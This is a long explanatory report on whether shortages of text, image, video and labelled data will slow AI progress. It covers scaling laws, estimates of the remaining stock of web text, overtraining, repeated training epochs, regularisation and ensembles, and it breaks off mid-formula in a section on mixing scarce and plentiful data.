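# Data Shortages After Text: Human Labels, Rare Cases and the Limits of Scaling AI

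## The argument that data will limit progress

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems learn most of their abilities from examples, and some forecasters expect progress to slow as the right examples become scarce. Their argument concerns foundation models, which are large models, like those behind today's chatbots, that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, treats a slowdown before 2030 as plausible, with data bottlenecks as one possible cause, but also treats steady progress and dramatic acceleration as plausible.

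Different writers stress different parts of the argument. In full it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Models improve when developers train them on more data, so continued progress needs a growing supply.
2. Good text, which has carried much of the progress so far, is finite.
3. What comes next (images, video, physical and professional skills) needs people to label the data or demonstrate the skill.
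4. Rare cases multiply the labels needed, because each kind of case needs examples of its own.
5. The last share of performance therefore comes slowly, and forecasts that extend the recent pace of progress will fail.

The third premise matters more than it may seem to. Without it, a developer who ran out of text could simply turn to video, which the web holds in enormous amounts. The fourth concerns what engineers call the long tail, the many cases that are each rare but together make up a large share of what a system meets. Suppose a delivery robot comes across a certain kind of obstacle once in 10,000 trips, and needs 100 labelled examples to cope with it. A developer who records trips at random must record about a million of them to get those 100, and someone may have to look through the whole million to find them. For an obstacle ten times rarer the figure is ten million. (The numbers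 are invented, but the proportion holds for any random collection.)

### Training data and labels

Developers count training data in tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a patch of an image or a stretch of sound. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) put one token at about 0.8 English words, so a 1,000-word article is roughly 1,250 tokens.

The first and broadest stage of training is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of mostly unlabelled data. Given the words "the kettle began to", the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the next word in the text is "whistle", the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "whistle" a little more likely next time. Nobody has to mark the right answer because the text already contains it, so developers could use so much of the web with so little human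 labour.

Post-training comes later and uses smaller, selected datasets, including demonstrations, ratings and tasks with scored outcomes. A developer might pay tax advisers to write good answers to a few thousand tax questions, then train the model on those answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this stage as highly labour-intensive, although synthetic data (training data that a model or simulator produces) has begun to reduce the labour.

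A label is information that a person or a machine adds to raw data, such as a radiologist's note that an X-ray shows a hairline fracture. A model can learn a good deal about X-rays by predicting missing patches of them, but the pixels do not include the diagnosis. Multimodal data, which is data in more than one form, can also lack needed information. A cooking video with a soundtrack and subtitles does not record how hard the cook presses on the knife, which a robot would need to know. Proponents of the third premise are referring to gaps like these.

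### The scaling law behind the first premise

The idea that models improve with data has a mathematical form. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and its amount of training data. For the best-known one, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens, and fitted this equation to the results:

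L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, a measure of the model's average error in predicting the next token. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, since nobody can always guess a writer's next word. A/N^a is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra error from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these two errors are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as the model and the dataset grow. The published values are 1.69 for E, 406.4 for A, 410.7 for B, about 0.34 for a and about 0.28 for b.

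Two models from the same study illustrate this. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training data. Chinchilla, which gave the law its usual name, used the same amount of computing but had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With the law's published values, Gopher's limited size adds about 0.05 to its loss and its limited data adds about 0.25. For Chinchilla the figures are about 0.08 and 0.16, a smaller total. Chinchilla also answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a set of exam-like questions in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60%.

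Because the exponents are well below one, returns diminish steeply. With b at 0.28, a developer needs about twelve times as much data each time it halves the data term. The true increase is probably smaller. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published graph and refitted the equation. They got exponents of about 0.35 for size and 0.37 for data, which lowers the twelvefold increase to just under sevenfold. The earlier values were off because the fitting software had stopped before it reached the best answer and the published exponents were rounded too coarsely.

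The refit does not change the main practical finding that model size and training data should grow in roughly equal proportion. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model with a trillion parameters would need about 21 trillion tokens to make the best use of its computing budget, and one with ten trillion parameters about 216 trillion. Demand on that scale strengthens the second premise. Villalobos and colleagues expect developers to reach the limit of public human text between 2026 and 2032 if trends continue.

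The law applies more narrowly than people sometimes assume. It predicts a model's error in guessing the next token, which is related to skill at a job but not the same thing. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models that made less than one full pass through their training data, so it does not show what happens when developers reuse text. They expected a similar trade-off between model size and data for other media, but tested only text and computer code.

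### Ramani and Wang's 2023 essay

An early full statement of the argument appeared in *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, published in June 2023 in The Gradient, an online magazine about AI. Arjun Ramani, a correspondent at The Economist, and Zhengdong Wang, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, wrote it to temper the expectation that AI would push economic growth far beyond its historical ceiling of about 3% per person a year. Data was one part of their case, which also covered robotics, regulation and the social side of work.

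Ramani and Wang cited a warning from Villalobos and colleagues that high-quality language data might run out by 2026. They regarded synthetic data and more efficient learning as possible but far from complete solutions. They also noted that millions of workers were already annotating data, and that high-quality annotations were becoming more expensive. One engineer had told The Verge about buying examples of Socratic dialogues for up to $300 each. Ramani and Wang did not expect AI's dependence on human workers to end soon, partly because researchers who want AI to act on human values need humans to supply data about those values.

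Ramani and Wang then raised a more basic problem than the cost of labour. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without writing it down and often could not write it down if they tried. In an example they borrowed from the writer Dan Wang, a novice with a well-equipped kitchen and an extremely detailed recipe will still probably not cook a great dish. In their own jobs, they kept meeting questions that had no good answer online or in books, though some expert knew the answer and had never bothered to record it. Scraping the web would not recover that knowledge, so an AI system might have to acquire it by doing the work. They found it hard to imagine anyone letting a system learn on the job how to run a multinational firm or teach a child to swim.

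Ramani and Wang argued that automation has to deal with a long tail of tasks that are absent from the training data, hard to spell out, or too risky to hand over. Their examples were radiologists and drivers. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had advised hospitals to stop training radiologists, yet radiology job postings hit a record in 2021. Of 31 industry predictions about self-driving cars since 1960, 27 had reached their target dates by the time of the essay, and all 27 were wrong. Missing data is only one of the three obstacles, and neither the job postings nor the failed predictions show how much it mattered compared with the other two.

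The essay used an idea from the economist William Baumol, that the slowest-improving sector holds back the whole economy, to explain why the leftover tasks would matter so much even if AI did everything else well. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy might only double in size, because people still need buildings. Similarly, a scientist whose software summarises every paper instantly still has to pipette fluids into test tubes before writing the next one. On this view, the value of all the earlier progress depends largely on the last share of performance. The essay gave no estimate of how many labels the rare cases would take, so it offered the fourth premise only as an intuition.

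The essay is now dated. It cited OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a telling sign, but GPT-5 has since been released. It also quoted an analysis that dismissed another tenfold increase in computing as impractical because the hardware would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. AI developers have since announced data-centre investments of that order. In *AI's Reluctant Believer*, an interview for the podcast Dialectic, Wang, one of the essay's authors, recalls once thinking that artificial general intelligence would not arrive in his lifetime, but he now thinks it will.

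People still make the essay's argument, but they now emphasize expertise rather than bulk annotation. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, makes a version of it in *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* (2026), which disputes the inference that once AI can do AI research, systems that surpass humans in every field will follow shortly. Reed told the publication Transformer, for *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, that much of the necessary data does not exist yet because it is in people's heads or depends on studies nobody has run. Reed suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated the job, it would take months of recording to begin and the first attempt would fail.

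Transformer also reports that, according to sceptics, current models do not understand messy real-world settings well enough to generate realistic synthetic data about them, and will not gain that understanding without real data.

### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Running out of data" can mean several things. Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought separates these meanings in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) and credits the distinction to Herbie Bradley. Davidson concludes that data shortages will slow a rapid acceleration of AI progress but not stop it.

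Data quantity is the amount of each kind of material the developer already has, such as Wikipedia articles. Data quality is how well the examples demonstrate a skill already in the dataset. A developer with many mediocre solutions to hard mathematics problems would benefit from careful step-by-step solutions by experts. Data coverage is the range of skills and knowledge in the dataset. Davidson gives the example of a developer who has many finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anyone built them. More finished spreadsheets would add quantity but still wouldn't show the building process.

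Quality and coverage can be hard to separate in practice. Villalobos and colleagues note that the field has no standard measure of quality, and use a working definition under which one dataset is better than another of similar size if training on it leads to higher performance. By that definition, a dataset could be better because its examples are more accurate or because it teaches something new. Davidson's terms keep the two apart, which helps here because the steps of the argument concern different shortages.

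| Step in the argument | Shortage | What would be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Models improve with more data | Quantity | More tokens of the kinds already in use |
| Good text is finite | Quantity and quality | Fresh text, especially accurate and well-written text |
| Images, video and skills need human labels | Mostly coverage, with quality where only experts can demonstrate the skill | A record of how a technician repairs a machine |
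| Rare cases multiply the labels | Coverage | Enough examples of each unusual case |
| The last share of performance comes slowly | Whichever of these shortages persists | Data for the tasks that models still fail |

The fourth step shows how a gap in coverage can turn into a shortage of quantity. The developer of the delivery robot lacks examples of one obstacle and tries to get them by recording a million ordinary trips. A developer who could find or stage the obstacle on purpose would need only the 100 examples. The scaling law cannot be used to tell which situation applies, because every token adds equally to D, whether it comes from the millionth ordinary trip or the first recording of something new.

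## How much text, image and video data is left

In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues estimated the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This was a heavy revision of the estimate they first published in 2022. Most of the researchers have worked at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the data, computing and money that go into AI.

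### Counting the text on the web

Nobody has a complete list of the web's pages, so Villalobos and colleagues estimated the size of Google's search index instead. They measured how often 100 words, from common to rare, appear in a large sample of clean web pages, then looked up how many results Google reported for each. If a word appears on one in every 1,000 pages in the sample and Google reports 250 million results, the index should hold about 250 billion pages. The estimates from the 100 words had a median of 250 billion pages and a 95% interval from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion. Common Crawl, a free web archive that many developers start from, has about 75 billion unique addresses.

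Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) estimates that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens after duplicates are removed, or roughly 2,000 tokens a page. This estimate is uncertain because Google's ordinary search page reports about half as many results as the programming interface that Villalobos and colleagues used, a difference that changes the total by a factor of two. About 45% of pages in Common Crawl are in English, but another survey puts the English share of the web at 20%. If that survey is right, the total could be 2.25 times larger.

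Epoch AI divides the stock of 500 trillion tokens by about five, to 100 trillion, because a lot of web text is too poor to train on. (Filtering for FineWeb, a public dataset of web pages, removed about 85% of the tokens, so a factor of five isn't extreme.) Developers can also train on the same text several times before it stops helping much, as the next section explains. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this expands the stock two to five times, to between 200 and 500 trillion. The 300 trillion tokens are therefore closer to 100 trillion tokens of decent text, counted about three times.

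### When demand catches up

Villalobos and colleagues forecast demand by combining a projection of past growth in training datasets with one based on computing power. Under the equal-proportion rule for model size and data, the best dataset size rises with the square root of the computing budget. Computing for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year, so the data needed roughly doubles every year, while the stock of text grows by only about 7%. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that there is enough text for a training run of 5 × 10^28 arithmetic operations, which they expect in 2028. Their 80% interval for full use of the stock runs from 2026 to 2032.

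Because demand grows so fast, even a large error in the estimated stock changes the date it runs out by only a few years. With demand doubling every year, a stock ten times larger would last a little over three years longer.

The date also depends on how developers divide their computing between model size and training data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, and producing each token of an answer takes about 2N. A developer who halves N and doubles D uses the same amount of computation for training, but half as much for each token the model later produces. The model is slightly worse than the best one that could have been trained with that computation, but a company with millions of users often saves enough on answers to justify the loss. This practice is called overtraining.

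Overtraining is usually measured by the ratio of training tokens to parameters, which is about 20 under the standard rule. Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter, about eleven times the standard ratio. Halving the model and doubling the data quadruples the ratio, so at a fixed compute budget the data needed grows with the square root of the overtraining factor. Fivefold overtraining takes about 2.2 times the data, and a hundredfold takes ten times. If demand doubles each year, this brings full use of the data forward from 2028 to about 2027 and 2025 respectively, the same dates that Villalobos and colleagues get from their fuller model. In that model, the level of overtraining is set to maximise a developer's profit, and it rises when customers respond more strongly to price and quality.

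Progress would not stop as soon as developers had used all the available text, because they could keep training larger models on it. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that, with 300 trillion tokens, this could match the gains from up to a hundredfold further growth in ordinary, balanced training, though it would take 100 to 1,000 times more computing. Progress would continue for another three to six years, slowing until it reached a plateau.

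### Why the 2022 forecast came too early

The warning Ramani and Wang cited, that high-quality text would run out by 2026, came from the 2022 version. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022) summarized that version in *Will we run out of ML data?*, which put the median date for high-quality text even earlier, in 2024, under both of their projections. They expected lower-quality text to run out between 2030 and 2050.

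They had estimated the stock of high-quality text from its scarcest sources. They put the world's digitised books at 0.6 to 1.8 trillion words, scientific papers at 0.6 to 1 trillion, and public code at the equivalent of 0.3 to 4.2 trillion. These sources made up roughly 30% to 50% of the text in the training datasets of the time, and the rest came mostly from the web. Assuming that future datasets would keep the same proportions, they arrived at a total of about 9 trillion words, or 11 trillion tokens. This assumption lowered the total because the supply of books and papers limited how much web text a developer could use, however much existed.

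Two findings from 2023 moved the date when text was expected to run out from 2024 to 2028. The first was that carefully filtered web pages can train a better model than curated collections, which removed the need for the recipe and raised the estimate of usable text about fivefold. The second was that models can make several passes over their data without much harm, which raised the estimate by another factor of two to five.

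The team's view changed less than it seems, because in 2022 its members estimated only about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training runs by 2040.

### The record so far

Training datasets did reach the size that the 2022 forecast called the limit, and at about the predicted time. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, in April 2024, already exceeded the central estimate of 11 trillion. A year later Alibaba passed the top of the range, about 21 trillion, with Qwen3. The projection of demand was good, and the stock was what the forecasters had got wrong. (In fairness, they had sized English text, and recent datasets contain many other languages.)

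The 2024 forecast is harder to judge. Epoch AI keeps a database of training-set sizes, which have grown about 3.7-fold a year for language models over the long run. Its figures for some large models with downloadable weights run to August 2025:

| Model | Developer | Release | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Meta | April 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Alibaba | September 2024 | 18 trillion |
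| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 15 trillion |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 30 trillion, including images |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba | April 2025 | 36 trillion |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot | July 2025 | 16 trillion |
| GLM 4.5 | Zhipu AI | August 2025 | 23 trillion |

The size of the largest dataset in the table grew 2.4-fold between April 2024 and April 2025, slower than the long-run trend, and the two later models used less data. If the largest datasets double every year from Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens, they will reach 300 trillion around the middle of 2028. If they grow 3.7-fold a year, they will get there around the end of 2026. Both dates are inside the forecast interval, so it is too early to tell whether the forecast is right. But if Qwen3's tokens were all different, Alibaba had already used the equivalent of a third of the roughly 100 trillion tokens that remain after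 filtering.

Qwen3 also shows how far overtraining has gone. The model uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for any one token, which reduces the computing needed to run it. A conventional model trained with the same computing at the standard ratio would have needed about 4 trillion tokens, and Alibaba used nine times that. The comparison is loose because researchers poorly understand how such partly active models scale. The database also lists 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, against 23 trillion for a smaller gpt-oss model released on the same day. The 150 trillion figure deserves little weight because it is far out of line with the other figures and comes with little explanation, though it would change this assessment if it were right.

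Developers of closed models seldom publish how much data they use, so outsiders have to infer it. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, this would require about 41 trillion tokens. Using ten times as many tokens per parameter would raise the figure to around 130 trillion, while any computing that xAI spent on later stages of training would lower it. The largest closed models may therefore be considerably nearer the limit than the open ones, but these estimates are too rough to be sure.

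Some people in the industry think that developers have already run out of data. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in a livestream reported in TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'* that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge". This doesn't fit the numbers above if it refers to all public text. It is more plausible for books, papers and code, which the 2022 estimates put at 1.5 to 7 trillion words in total, less than the text in one current training set.

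There is no newer estimate of the stock than the 300 trillion figure, so the matter remains unsettled. The items from April to November 2026 on Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page are about chips, data centres, running costs and robot production.

### Text that developers cannot freely use

Google's index gives a high starting estimate of the text available to AI developers, because a website's owner can allow a search engine's crawler but block an AI developer's. Common Crawl covers less of the web. Pew Research Center, which uses the archive to study the web, notes that it probably under-represents sites with paywalls or logins.

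Copyright is a further limit. The courts have not settled whether training a general-purpose model on published text counts as fair use. In 2024, Epoch AI doubted that copyright would greatly reduce the volume of available text, since individual bloggers can rarely prove that a developer used their work or afford to sue. Large publishers can do both, but several have sold licences instead. OpenAI has signed agreements with companies including Stack Overflow, The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media. The losses would therefore fall mostly on books and reputable news, which are a small part of the total but some of the best of it, so copyright threatens the quality of the data more than the quantity.

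Private text is plentiful by comparison. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Facebook holds about 100 trillion tokens of posts and comments, that all closed platforms together hold about a quadrillion (a thousand trillion), and that messaging apps hold about as much again. For messaging apps, they assumed 100 billion messages a day with an average of 4.5 tokens each, though their own conversion rate gives about seven tokens per message. This error hardly matters because they trust their estimates only to within a factor of ten.

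Adding all of this to the public web would delay the bottleneck by only about a year and a half because demand grows so quickly. Villalobos and colleagues don't expect this to happen. It would gravely breach users' privacy, the text is probably worse than ordinary web pages, and competing companies each own part of it, so no single developer could train on all of it.

A growing share of new public text is written by AI. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, ran a detection program on 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl. In the sample from July 2026, 10% of pages showed significant signs of AI authorship. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the share was over a third. The program also flagged about 1% of .com pages from 2021, when little AI text existed, so false alarms probably account for only a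 small part of the 10%. The figure of over a third is less certain, because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and those pages may not be typical.

Machine-written pages have little effect on the total volume of human text. Even if they replaced a third of new human text, the stock would grow by about 5% a year instead of 7%, and demand is growing much faster than either rate. Developers can still get archives from before 2022, but recent human writing will be harder to collect, especially from commercial sites. In 2026 the program flagged about 10% of pages on .com addresses as machine-written, compared with about 1% on .edu and .gov.

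### Images, video and sound

The 2022 study included a first estimate of visual data. Villalobos and colleagues added pictures shared on social media to YouTube footage, counting one second of video as one image, and estimated that the internet held 8 to 23 trillion images. The largest image dataset at the time had 3 billion. They expected developers to exhaust the supply between 2030 and 2060, but they had spent less time on this part and advised readers to treat the estimate as a lower bound. It does look hasty, since their table gives a median of 4.4 trillion, which is below the range in the same table.

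Epoch AI's 2024 analysis converted these media into text-equivalent tokens so that they could be added to the text:

| Medium | Amount online | Tokens per unit | Total, central guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 250 billion pages | about 2,000 | 500 trillion |
| Images | about 10 trillion | 22 (range 2 to 290) | 220 trillion |
| Video | about 10 trillion seconds | 22 (range 2 to 290) | 220 trillion |
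| Sound | 0.5 to 1 trillion seconds | up to 100 | 50 to 100 trillion |

The central estimates put images and video together at slightly less than the stock of raw text, with audio adding comparatively little. After adjusting for quality, repeated passes and growth to 2030, Epoch AI estimated the effective stock across all media at 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens. That estimate is very uncertain, since the top of the range is 50 times the bottom.

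Much of the width comes from the third column because a picture, unlike a written word, has no natural unit, and its token count depends on the program that encodes it. Chameleon, a text-and-image model, uses 1,024 tokens for a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, while OpenAI's GPT-4o charged users for 255 tokens for the same size. A more compact encoder represents a smaller picture with 32 tokens, each drawn from a vocabulary of 2^11 symbols. Text tokens usually come from a vocabulary of about 2^16, so each image token carries 11/16 as much information, and all 32 carry about as much as 22 text tokens. Other researchers compared a tiny picture with its written description and found that the picture added only about as much information as two or three words.

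Video is harder to measure in tokens than images are, because each frame is nearly the same as the next. A good photograph takes up about 2 megabytes, while a second of compressed high-definition video takes up about 0.2 megabytes. A second of video is worth between 2 and 13 tokens if the useful content is mostly speech, but that rate misses nearly everything if the useful content is the movement of hands and objects. The world's online video comes to 20 trillion tokens at 2 tokens a second, and 2.9 quadrillion at 290 tokens a second.

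Even the amount of video is uncertain. YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that it therefore holds about 7% of all video, and scaled up its footage to estimate a total on the order of a quadrillion tokens. Epoch AI instead took the 7% as a sign that YouTube is so large that other sources cannot add much.

However much video exists now, people can add to it far more easily than to text. Manufacturers made about 7 billion camera sensors in 2020, and if all of them recorded for a year, they would produce roughly a thousand times the video now on the web, though most of the footage would show very little happening. Telescopes and gene sequencers also produce enormous amounts of data, but it is extremely repetitive.

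### Whether pictures and sound improve language

Developers who want a model to understand pictures can train it directly on the stock of images and video, although some tasks also need labels, which a later section covers. But developers who have run out of text need evidence that training on video improves a model's writing, mathematics or planning. Researchers call this effect transfer.

There is little evidence on whether adding other media to text improves models. In experiments that both Villalobos and colleagues and Epoch AI cite, training on an even mix of text and another medium helped somewhat with both. Models trained on speech and text together did better than models trained on either alone, and the benefit seemed to grow with scale. However, speech is the easy case because it is already language. Epoch AI concluded in 2024 that there was too little research on transfer to say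 whether multimodal data would help in general, but it still counted images and video in its forecast of how far training could grow. That forecast covers how much data developers could train a model on, not how much better the model would reason.

Transcribing each second of speech yields about three tokens of text. One large index lists 143 million podcast episodes, which would yield about a trillion tokens. Even if all 10 trillion seconds of online video contained continuous talk, transcribing them would produce 30 trillion tokens, fewer than Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

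## Getting more from the same data

The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens assumes that developers will train on good text several times. Researchers call one full pass through a dataset an epoch. The first few epochs help a model almost as much as new text would, because each pass changes the parameters only slightly and leaves plenty still to learn. Later epochs help less. Eventually the model lowers its error mostly by memorising particular pages, such as the exact wording of a product listing, which doesn't help it with pages it has never seen. Researchers check for this by testing the model on held-out text, which they keep out of training. If the error on that text starts to rise while the error on the training text keeps falling, the model is overfitting.

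### The four-epoch rule

Many developers train for about four epochs, or passes through the data, a rule of thumb that dates from 2023. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained one 8.7-billion-parameter model on the same 44 billion tokens four times. Its error on held-out text was only 0.5% higher than that of a same-sized model trained once on 178 billion different tokens.

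Muennighoff and colleagues summarised their runs with a formula for effective data, the amount of fresh text that would help as much as the repeated text did:

D' = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant estimated at about 15. Training for four epochs is then equivalent to training on about 3.7U fresh tokens, and sixteen epochs are equivalent to about 10.5U. However many times a developer repeats the data, the equivalent amount of fresh text never exceeds about 16U.

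Developers with more computing than text can still get better results from the same data. With only 100 million unique tokens, Muennighoff and colleagues more than halved the loss by using much larger models and many more epochs than usual, though this took about 7,000 times as much computing. They also found that adding Python code to ordinary text could help as much as doubling the text, even when they tested the model only on ordinary language.

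However, real models can get worse with more epochs, while the formula only allows their improvement to level off. Muennighoff and colleagues saw this in models trained for 44 epochs, whose final loss was well above the formula's prediction.

### Counting the harm of repetition

The most recent measurements come from Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*. They compared each repeated run with a single pass over the same text and with a single pass over an equal total of fresh text. In a second epoch, a token was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 of a fresh one. (A value above 1 is probably measurement error.) Repeated tokens fell to half the value of fresh ones, on average, after about this many epochs:

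2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

D/N is the ratio of training tokens to parameters, counting repeats. The formula gives about 5.5 epochs at the standard ratio of 20, and just under ten at Llama 3 70B's ratio of 214. If repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones, those epochs stretch the unique text by factors of about 3.3 and 5.4, close to the range of two to five that Villalobos and colleagues assumed. Overtraining uses up text faster, but it also reduces the harm from repeating it. The largest model used to derive the formula had only 361 million parameters, so applying it to Llama 3 is a big extrapolation.

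The problem is harder for a developer who has run out of text, because the models keep growing while the dataset stays the same size. When Chai and Xiong held the dataset fixed, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. Of the runs that repeated data and that they could check, about a quarter ended up worse than a single pass over the same text. Repeating one portion of the data several times before moving on to the next did much more damage than spreading the repeats out.

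To represent this damage, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, count every repeated token as fresh in the usual scaling law, then add a separate penalty for overfitting:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b + P × R × N/U

The penalty grows with the number of repeats and the size of the model, and shrinks as the amount of unique text increases. Lovelace and colleagues fitted this law to models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens for up to 16 epochs. With ordinary settings, P came to 0.0231. A model with as many parameters as unique tokens, trained for eight epochs (seven repeats), has a penalty of 7 × 0.0231, or about 0.16. The law explained 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A more detailed version, in which doubling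 the repeats more than triples the penalty, fitted better still.

The new law favours larger models trained for fewer epochs, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that extra computing should go to more epochs rather than larger models. Lovelace and colleagues compared the two laws using 500 million unique tokens and a fixed computing budget. The older law's best choice was a model with 950 million parameters trained for seven epochs, and the new law's was a model with 2.2 billion parameters trained for three. The larger model had a perplexity of 17.7, against 19.3 for the smaller one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better.) Lovelace and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the basic scaling law used in the 2023 analysis, which came from another team's runs. When they refitted that law to Muennighoff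 and colleagues' own single-epoch runs, the 2023 method also favoured larger models and fewer epochs.

### Regularisation and ensembles

Regularisation techniques discourage memorising. The most important one here is weight decay, which shrinks the model's parameters slightly towards zero at every training step. A pattern that recurs throughout the data keeps pushing the relevant parameters away from zero, while a detail from a single page tends to fade. When Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0, P fell by about 70%, from 0.0231 to 0.0071.

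Strong weight decay makes a model worse if the model is trained on its data only once, so developers with plenty of text had no reason to use it. With 250 million unique tokens, it started to help once training reached about 3 × 10^18 arithmetic operations. At 10^19 operations, the model with strong weight decay had a lower (better) perplexity than the ordinary one, 20.3 against 23.1.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) studied how good a model could become with 200 million tokens of web text and no limit on computing. With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters eventually made the model worse, and one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best weight decay for the larger models was about 30 times the usual value. With that setting, the loss fell steadily as the models grew, following 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02, where N is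 the number of parameters in billions. By this formula, a model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43.

Kim and colleagues reduced the loss further with ensembles, in which the developer trains several models separately on the same text and averages their predictions. This may work because each model learns different useful patterns from the same data. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models already beat the predicted limit for a single model of any size.

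| Training recipe, 200 million tokens | Loss | Data saved against the standard recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with the best settings | 3.75 | none |
| Strong weight decay, unlimited parameters | 3.43 | 2.29-fold |
| The same, with unlimited ensemble members | 3.17 | 5.17-fold |

The last two rows are extrapolations to models that nobody could train. Of the models Kim and colleagues trained, the best single model reduced the data needed by a factor of 2.09, and an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models reduced it by a factor of 3.75. If demand for data doubles every year, a fivefold reduction in the data needed postpones a shortage by a little over two years.

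Running several models for every answer would be expensive, but a developer can instead train a single model on text they generate. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, then trained one 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The single model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

They also reported a much larger saving, 17.5-fold, when they gave an existing model further training on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion averaged 39.2%. This comparison overstates the benefit of the ensemble, because smaller training batches and repeated epochs alone raised a single model's score from 30.6% to 35.8%, and the model trained on 73 billion tokens was not tuned in the same way.

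Further improvements have been smaller. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) started from strong weight decay and trained each model on two copies of the text, one intact and one with randomly chosen tokens hidden. A model can't rely on a memorised phrase when part of it is missing. With 100 million unique tokens, the method lowered the loss by about 0.006 for a model with 72 million parameters and by 0.03 for one with 1.4 billion. Xu and colleagues estimate that the method is worth about 1.3 times as much unique data. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, rose by ten points, but the unmodified model had scored 45%, which is worse than guessing.

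The same experiments weakened the case for diffusion language models, which learn to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a passage rather than predict the next one. These models had seemed to learn much more from repeated data than conventional models. Xu and colleagues found the same advantage at ordinary weight decay, with a loss of 3.60 against 3.88 for a conventional model. With strong weight decay, the losses were 3.48 and 3.42, so most of the apparent advantage had come from poor regularisation of the conventional model.

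Researchers also compete on this problem in the Slowrun challenge, which allows 100 million tokens of web text and unlimited computing, and the lowest loss wins. *q0* (2026) reports that the baseline for its experiments in that setting matches reference models trained on a billion tokens, a tenfold saving in data. Some of the gap exists because the reference recipe does very badly on small datasets, with a loss of 4.73 on 100 million tokens compared with 3.05 on a billion.

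All of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. Kim and colleagues found that the savings held steady up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from fitted curves that this will continue. But Llama 3's dataset is more than 9,000 times larger than the largest they tested.

### Mixing scarce data with plentiful data

Developers rarely repeat all their data equally, because they more often have a small amount of valuable text, such as mathematics or a less common language, and a huge amount of general text. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues at Apple (2026) used more than 2,000 training runs to find the best mixture, with models of 101 million to 805 million parameters. They could reuse the scarce text 15 to 20 times before the results got worse, far more than the four-epoch rule allows. The fresh general text acts as a regulariser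 by limiting how much the model memorises the scarce text.

Suppose a developer has U tokens of German, unlimited English, and a training run of D tokens in total. If German makes up a share s of the run, the model sees each German token r = s × D/U times. Sedova and colleagues calculate the effective amount of data as:

D_eff = (1 − s) × D + t × U × [1 + K × (1 − e^(−(r−1)/K))]

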